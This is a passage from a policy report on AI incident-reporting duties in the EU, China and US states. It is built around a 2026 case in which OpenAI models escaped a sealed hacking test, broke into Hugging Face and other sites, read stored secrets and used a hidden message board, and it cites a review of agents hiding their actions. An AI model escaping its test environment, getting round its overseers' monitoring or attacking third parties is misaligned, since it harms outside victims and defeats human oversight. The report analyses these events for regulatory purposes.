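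Elsewhere, people have been able to prove more by combining their reports. The FairFare project collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers, who used the results to organise and to influence legislation. Mozilla asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching, and found that the site's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of them and that non-English speakers fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

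Who runs a reporting system affects what it can achieve. A developer can compare reports with its logs and withdraw a faulty update the same day, but it can also ignore an unwelcome pattern. An outside group can publish the pattern but can't fix the model, and it may not know when the developer last changed the model. If doctors at a hospital report that an AI tool for writing up appointments makes mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule, the hospital can warn staff at once and press the supplier for a correction.

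Combining reports does not remove the bias in who sends them. If Spanish-speaking parents rarely use the pharmacy's form, a fault that affects only them could look like a few isolated mistakes. The pharmacy could check by contacting a random sample of the app's users, including people who never complained, and asking what weight they entered and what dose they received.

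## Reporting and monitoring duties in the European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to assess their AI products before release, monitor them afterwards and report serious incidents. These duties cover high-risk systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, policing and emergency care, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. General-purpose models with systemic risk are the most capable models, and the law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. As of December 2026, the duties on these models are in force, but those on high-risk systems will have little practical effect for at least another year.

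Most AI products fall into neither group. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act, the estimate was that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

### Monitoring a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, and make sure it keeps logs and allows human oversight. *Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires the provider to check that the system still meets these requirements in use. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as people use it. Where relevant, it must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems.

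The data can come from deployers or from other sources. Police and other law enforcement bodies do not have to share sensitive operational data, so providers may know least about systems whose mistakes could lead to wrongful arrests.

The provider sets out its monitoring methods in a plan, which forms part of the technical file it prepares before sale. The Act originally required the Commission to prescribe a mandatory template for these plans. Amendments in 2026 replaced this requirement with guidance and an optional template, due by 2 September 2027, to give businesses more flexibility. Regulators may find it harder to compare plans as a result.

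Deployers must monitor the system and pass relevant information to the provider. If they discover a serious incident, they must tell the provider immediately and then the authorities. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a deployer that gets no answer from the provider within 24 hours takes over the provider's duty to report, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

### What happens after a serious incident

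Article 3(49) of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

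The table gives the deadline for a first report on a high-risk system under the European Commission's text of *Article 73*. The last column gives the deadlines that signatories of the Code of Practice have accepted for general-purpose models.

| Result | High-risk system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| A "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
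| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

Suppose that in March 2028 a new AI system for ranking emergency calls gives a man's heart attack a low priority. The dispatcher follows the ranking, and the man dies before the ambulance arrives. The word "indirectly" covers cases like this, in which a person acts on the system's output. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), includes a similar example, in which an AI system's wrong analysis leads a doctor to make a decision that harms a patient.

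The provider must report a death as soon as it suspects that its system contributed to it. It must report other incidents once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. In both cases, the final deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the serious incident, not the day it establishes the cause. This is stricter than the old American rule for cars, under which General Motors could delay a report by not calling a fault a defect. A provider could still argue that it did not know the event was a "serious incident" until it knew that its system had played a part.

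It is also unclear whose awareness starts the reporting period, which begins when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the knowledge of the deployer, here the dispatch centre, starts the period, a provider that hears of the death on the ninth day has one day left to report it. If the deployer's knowledge matters only when the deployer files the report, a dispatch centre that is slow to pass on the news could delay the provider's report.

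The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, it could not retrain the ranking model before giving notice, though the article does not require it to wait for permission.

The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened. If one company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the report usually goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. A national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall. It must notify the Commission immediately, even if it takes no measures. If the incident concerns fundamental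 rights, the authority must also tell the bodies that protect them.

A deadline for the authority that receives the report is useful, but Article 73 does not require authorities to share what they learn with other providers, whose systems might rank heart attacks just as badly.

### What the postponement changed

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date. It postponed the main rules for systems in sensitive areas to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

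Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the regulation did not postpone. Going by ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, they have applied since 2 August 2026. However, they concern only high-risk systems, and the regulation did postpone the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. So probably nobody has to file an Article 73 report yet.

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system released before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A public emergency service that installed its ranking software in 2026 would have until 2030 to comply, while a private employer could use recruitment software from the same year indefinitely without the provider having to monitor it or report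 incidents. The exemption also gives providers a reason to release systems before the deadline and to avoid major redesigns, including some that would make the systems safer.

### What developers of general-purpose models must do

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models with systemic risk since August 2025. Developers must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and protect it from theft. They must also track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must inform national authorities too.

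The Act does not specify how many days amount to undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines in days, but it is voluntary. Companies that refuse to sign it, such as Meta, have to show in some other way that they comply with Article 55.

Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the reporting periods start when a signatory learns that its model was involved. The five-day category covers theft of a model's weights, including cases where the model copies itself out of the developer's control. The Act's definition has no such category, so the Code could lead to a report before anyone suffers one of the four listed harms.

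According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories follow their first report with an update every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

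Signatories also promise to look for incidents by following news stories, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and the companies that build on their models a way to report problems. For wider monitoring, the Code suggests methods such as collecting feedback, offering rewards for finding flaws, and searching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of how people use the model.

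Under the Code, a signatory gives the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before releasing it. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that serious incidents and near misses can both require the signatory to update that report or reassess its whole safety framework. The AI Act never mentions near misses. A signatory therefore has to consider a near miss in its own risk assessment, but does not have to report it as a serious incident.

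### The first reports and the first questions

On 7 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over and filled with their own messages. This is the clearest public example of such a report under the AI Act. OpenAI also told the AI Office that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July.

The Commission did not say when it received the report on the wiki or which article the report came under. The agents had been active there since the spring, and Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew for weeks before the company said anything publicly. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay unless they know the filing date.

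Hennis doubts that OpenAI had to report the event, since nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and a few pages on a disused website hardly amount to serious harm to property. If he is right, the threshold would have allowed OpenAI not to report that a group of agents had acted on somebody else's website for months. It is encouraging that the company reported the event anyway, but it was under intense scrutiny by then, and a less prominent developer might have read the definition more narrowly.

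The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. He also called the Act "fully enforced", although its rules for high-risk systems had been postponed.

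The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews article, links the requests to the summer's break-ins and says the companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient.

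So the recipient did follow up, but it has limited means to do so often, because the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 16 November the AI Office also gave the Act's advisory forum an overview of recent incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Do the European rules cover accidents during testing?

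Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. It also defines a serious incident as something an AI system does, while the duty in Article 55 falls on model developers.

ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use" of a model. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One of the two models involved was already on the market, so the break-in is probably easier to bring under the Act than an escape by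 a model that only the developer's staff had used.

The gap in coverage before release is serious because the most dangerous failures may happen then. The EU could close it by stating that Article 55 applies whenever a model affects people or computers outside the developer's test environment, even if the developer has not released the model.

### Unclear causes and overlapping reports

Lawyers and researchers have criticised the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) warned that authorities would find it hard to apply the threshold uniformly. DLA Piper (2025) reported broad criticism from industry of terms that the Act leaves vague or undefined. The Act required guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published its draft almost eight weeks later, and the draft does not cover general-purpose models.

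Harm to fundamental rights is probably the hardest kind to report. If recruitment software ranks women lower than equally qualified men, individual applicants are unlikely to notice. The provider might find the pattern through its monitoring, but to report it as a serious incident, it would have to conclude that somebody had breached a legal obligation. Few companies will reach that conclusion quickly about their own product. A rule requiring a report when the gap between groups exceeded a set size would leave them less discretion.

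Another complaint is that one event can fall under several laws. A company that loses personal data normally has 72 hours to tell a data protection authority. The NIS2 Directive, an EU law on cybersecurity, requires companies in critical sectors to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A regulation known as DORA sets separate rules for how banks report computer failures.

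The AI Act reduces duplicate reporting. Under Article 73, a provider that already has equivalent reporting duties needs to report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives critical infrastructure covered by NIS2 as an example. The same limit applies to medical devices, whose makers report injuries under the device rules.

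This spares companies some paperwork but divides the evidence among regulators. The pharmacy app that miscalculates a child's dose would probably count as a medical device in the EU. The boy's overdose would be reported to a medical device regulator, while the AI authority would receive only reports about discrimination or other rights violations by the app. If the same model made similar errors in a bank's software, those reports would go to a third authority. National authorities would have to combine their records to see that the model was the common factor.

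The Commission has also proposed a single entry point for data breach and cybersecurity reports, which would let a company notify several authorities with one filing. These changes were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Finally, Article 73 contains no general duty to report near misses. If the dispatcher had noticed the man's symptoms and ignored the ranking, the man might have survived, and the provider would not have had to report the error. The provider's monitoring under Article 72 should still detect such cases if the dispatch centre records them, but the authority would hear of the fault only after it had seriously hurt someone.

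### China's duties on content and cybersecurity

China also combines checks before release with duties afterwards, but its rules for generative AI focus on the content that systems generate. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

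Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank for the assessment, and people check the answers. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse. A service could therefore pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, leaving many problems to detect through monitoring.

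After release, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and spreading it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If it finds a user breaking the law with the service, it must warn the user or restrict access, keep records and report the violation. It must also offer the public a way to complain and publish how long it takes to respond. The measures set no fixed deadline for the provider's reports to the authorities.

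Illegal content includes incitement to terrorism and ethnic hatred, but also incitement to subvert the state or undermine national unity. A chatbot's accurate answer about a political protest could therefore be reportable even if it hurt nobody. The wrong dose from the pharmacy app would be reportable only if the authorities treated it as harmful false information. Under the EU definition, by contrast, an injury can make almost any error by a high-risk system reportable, while offensive or illegal text is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

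The duty to report users may also discourage people from complaining to the provider about the answers they received.

Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to organisations that run networks in China and cover attacks, software flaws and technical failures that damage systems or data. The rules set four levels of severity and require fast reporting from the second lowest upward. An incident reaches that level if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan.

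| Who reports | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | 1 hour |
| Central government bodies | 2 hours |
| Other network operators | 4 hours |

Authorities must pass the most serious reports to the national level within an hour, or half an hour for critical infrastructure. An operator that does not yet know the cause can report the basic facts first and add the rest later. It must send a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. An operator may receive a lighter penalty, or none, if it had reasonable protections in place, followed its emergency plan and reported on time.

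These deadlines are much shorter than any in the AI Act. They make sense for an attack that is still spreading, when the authorities can warn other networks or help contain it. They would be less useful for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because nobody could learn much about the cause in four hours.

Under China's cybersecurity rules, an AI company would have to report a leak of two million users' conversations, but not an incident in which its model encouraged a user to harm himself. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers, the duty to report would fall first on the company whose network was damaged. The EU's Code of Practice instead puts the duty on the model's developer, which is more likely to know why the agent did it.

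In December 2025 China's internet regulator also published draft rules aimed more directly at harm to users, covering chatbots that imitate human personalities. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide or self-harm, the draft would require the provider to have a person take over the conversation and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

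## State reporting laws in the United States and their first test

California became the first US state to require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents when SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law's first hard case came six months later, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers. The state concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

### What California requires

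The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the law sets fines only for large ones.

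Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

| Event | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm results |
| The developer or user loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It does so outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

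A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft.

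These conditions make the law very narrow. If spies copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless somebody was hurt, whereas a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report it. The developer would probably not have to report the boy's overdose in the pharmacy example either, because the model neither escaped control nor deceived its developer.

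According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law does not define discovery. The Consumer Product Safety Commission presumes that a company knows what a diligent investigation would have found, but the state law contains no such presumption.

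The report can be very short. The law requires the office to ask for the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not require the developer to explain the cause, say who was affected or describe a fix. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

The office must review developers' reports, but the law does not require it to investigate, reply or warn other companies. It can pass reports to the governor, lawmakers, state agencies or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain the reports under the state's records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary for lawmakers and the governor, with the information aggregated and the names removed. There are so few frontier developers that the office may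 have to leave out the most useful details to avoid identifying a company.

If a large developer fails to report, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue.

Members of the public can also report incidents, through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office may review these reports but is not obliged to. The form must include a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which an outsider will often be unable to answer.

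The state can also receive some information when no incident has occurred. Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. These summaries give the state some view of models that nobody outside the company can use, but they cover only the dangers that the company has chosen to assess.

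Employees who assess or manage these risks can also report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for reporting. The section that protects them defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly, so that a theft of weights counts if it damages property. This definition helps determine which employees are protected but does not change what the company must report.

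### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November 2026.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. The reporting duty begins in 2027, and reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 defined incidents more broadly than California's law. It included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Amendments made before the act took effect brought its definitions much closer to California's, so New York may learn of incidents sooner without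 learning of many more.

Illinois followed in 2026. Its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold California uses for large developers. Illinois also requires an annual audit, which could help the state learn of incidents that companies have not reported. California requires no audit, but large developers must describe how they use outside assessors.

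CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state laws with the EU's AI Act and companies' own frameworks. It finds a loose consensus on frontier AI but disagreement over definitions and scope. For incident reporting, a small difference in wording can determine whether a company has to report.

### From the first warning to disclosure

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that only OpenAI used, could find and exploit software flaws. The tests ran in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to reveal the models' full abilities. While trying to solve the tests, the models escaped this environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

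| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff see an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 9 July | The models begin the break-out that leads to Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked |
| 19 July | Agents break into part of OpenAI's own internal systems |
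| 21 July | OpenAI says its models attacked Hugging Face |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |

OpenAI's technical report, as summarised by Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes the warnings in May and June. OpenAI had therefore noticed the behaviour about six weeks before the attack, but its response failed because staff saw the models getting around their restrictions and let the evaluation run. OpenAI conceded in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

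According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the company also took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to connect the attack with its own models. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. In its analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

According to Sabin, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

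OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. Later that summer, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it attributed the incident to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Its investigators had found that training sometimes rewarded models for succeeding by unintended methods, which may have taught them to look for such methods. A report filed in July would probably have missed this explanation, and SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to add it.

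The later review also found more victims. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of other organisations that its models might have affected them, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some cases involved bypassed security controls, while in others agents had only posted unwanted material on websites.

### The outside investigation

Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details so others in the industry could study them (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI promised a technical report and invited METR to assess the models' behaviour.

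METR had already said that a proper investigation would need investigators who could run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The actual investigation was much smaller. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI. They write that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

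Their report covers 26 June to 13 July, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out the first warnings in May and the break-in at OpenAI itself on 19 July, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of those events.

SB 53 does not provide for an independent investigation, so it would not have filled this gap even if the incident had been reportable. Other officials had to use their general powers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents. They could act only because the attack was already public.

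### Why the break-in fell below the threshold

The state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's wording largely explains this answer.

The clause on model weights requires death or bodily injury. The agents took code and credentials, but nobody was physically hurt, so the event would not have counted even if they had copied a frontier model's weights.

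The models' conduct fits the clause on catastrophic risk, but the damage they caused was too small. The law lists three kinds of conduct, and the models engaged in two of them: they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. However, the harm must come from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences. Even if the damage were that large, it would be only a tenth of the law's threshold for property damage.

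The loss-of-control clause also requires death or bodily injury. It otherwise seems to fit the case, since OpenAI's models left their test environment and attacked another company without its knowledge.

Whether the clause on deception applies is less clear, because it requires no injury. OpenAI could argue that the models broke through its controls without deceiving anyone, and during a hacking test with some safeguards switched off. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking inside a sealed environment, not to see whether the models would escape. Agents that coordinate on an unauthorised message board may also be evading monitoring, though using a hidden channel is not necessarily deceptive.

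The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts saw the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. That supports treating the incident as reportable, but greater hacking ability is not the same as deceiving the developer. The state's answer is defensible, although a regulator reading the clause broadly could have reached the opposite one.

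California's SB 53 could have covered the break-in, even though the research model was unreleased, if the law's threshold for harm had been lower. The law covers a developer from the moment it starts training a frontier model, and the report form must include a question about internal use. SB 53 is clearer about unreleased models than the EU's AI Act, whose application to models that escape from a test is disputed.

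The state's first annual summary may therefore omit the best-known AI incident of 2026, because the summary covers only critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed.

### OpenAI and Wiener call for a stronger law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to strengthen the law in August 2026. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computers or accessing confidential information, and to set stricter cybersecurity rules throughout development.

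The article includes the objection that such rules could protect OpenAI from competitors with less money. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A rule limited to developers with more than $500 million in revenue would spare most start-ups, but could still favour the richest of the companies it covers.

Requiring developers to monitor tests with safeguards like those OpenAI uses for its released products might have stopped the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, those safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. But OpenAI already had a monitoring tool that raised an alarm on 27 June, and its staff let the test continue. A monitoring rule therefore also has to specify who must respond to an alarm, when they must stop the test and when they must tell the government.

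State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Such incidents included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, as they did in New York's original bill.

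Wiener is probably right that SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. OpenAI had asked its models to solve hacking problems, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and the attack was good evidence that the models could do more serious damage. It is less clear that the bill would have covered the warnings in May and June. OpenAI could have argued that an unauthorised message board and some internet access did not demonstrably increase the risk of a disaster.

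### California's order and its recommendations

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed and responded to alarm over rogue AI incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Through it, he convened experts to recommend changes to state law and told agencies to speed up work on SB 813's independent verifiers and the register of AI auditors. The order did not make a similar attack reportable, because a governor cannot change the definition in SB 53 by order.

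The recommendations came two months later. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they include baseline safety standards set by the state and mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also expand incident reporting and require developers to have a verified way to shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could also limit the use of AI to develop more powerful versions of itself.

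The announcement does not specify what the wider reporting duty would cover. If the duty kept the injury requirement and only added new kinds of accident, OpenAI could still have chosen not to report. Independent testing might have done more, because an outside tester visiting in June could have asked how the agents had reached the internet in May. The tester would have needed access to records of earlier failures as well as to the model.

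The power to order a shutdown also depends on reporting. In late June the state could have told OpenAI to stop the evaluation only if it had known the agents were getting around their restrictions. By the time Hugging Face announced the attack, the agents had already been inside its systems.

| Rule | Warnings in May and June | Attack in July |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as passed | No report required | No report required, according to the state |
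| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Unclear | Report probably required |
| SB 53 with no injury requirement for loss of control | Report required if getting around the test's restrictions counts as loss of control | Report required |
| OpenAI's proposal | Monitoring required, but not necessarily a report | Earlier detection likely, but not necessarily a report |
| November recommendations | Depends on the new definition | Depends on the new definition |

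The simplest fix would be to require developers to report a loss of control when a model enters an outside computer system without permission, even if nobody is hurt. That would cover the July attack and probably some earlier ones. LawAI describes an incident in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Both came to light only later. If OpenAI had noticed and reported either one promptly, California could have asked the company about its test environments before the attack on Hugging Face.

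To cover the warnings inside OpenAI, the law would also have to include some near misses, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed. The deadline would matter too, because a 15-day deadline counted from the alarm on 27 June would have expired on 12 July, three days after the break-out began. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, giving officials nine days to act before the break-out.

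A lower threshold would bring in more reports, but probably not an unmanageable number. In May 2026 METR published a review of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done. Others surely went undetected, and the total will grow as companies use more agents. Still, a few specialists could read several dozen reports a year and follow up on the most serious.

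In its guide *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment agrees that California must ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. It expects incidents to become more frequent and consequential, and warns that early decisions, such as how the state sorts incoming reports, will shape the system for years. One of the guide's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the office has at least some of the expertise it will need.

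SB 53 requires an annual review, starting by January 2027, of its definitions of "frontier model" and the two categories of developer. The requirement doesn't include "critical safety incident", so lawmakers will have to take up that definition separately. Newsom may no longer be governor when they do, since his term ends in January. Before November's election, neither candidate to succeed him had committed to firm policies on AI safety, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026).

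### Will Washington replace the state laws?

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report incidents. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked in *Message Incoming* whether a company that found a dangerous new capability would tell the public, tell the government confidentially or quietly fix the problem. They responded with the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a voluntary national hub. The White House task force's demand for reports in October 2026 sounded stricter but had no stated penalties.

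After the summer's break-ins, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said voluntary reports were not enough. Arnold wanted mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use their models internally. SB 53 requires some reporting and provides some visibility into internal use, but it creates no new powers of investigation.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and tied some broadband funding to a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal law that would override state AI regulation (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). Two earlier attempts in Congress to override state regulation had failed. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the reporting duties stand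 unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

Supporters of a single national standard have a reasonable case. A company that discovers a break-in should not have to spend its first days working out which states require a report and how each defines an incident. The R Street Institute, which favours lighter regulation, lists the RAISE Act among the state AI laws it opposes and complains of paperwork and unclear reporting requirements. National figures would also be more useful than separate state summaries. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible companies for harm done by the least responsible.

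To avoid duplicate reports, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's reporting requirements, if the federal reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this option and fails to meet the federal standards also violates California's law. Federal guidance that the Office accepts could therefore become enforceable in California even if it carries no penalties of its own.

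A federal law that overrode state laws and required prompt reports of break-ins would improve on SB 53, whose reporting threshold did not cover this break-in. If Congress overrode state laws without requiring reports itself, American officials would again depend on developers to volunteer the information or on victims such as Hugging Face to disclose it first.
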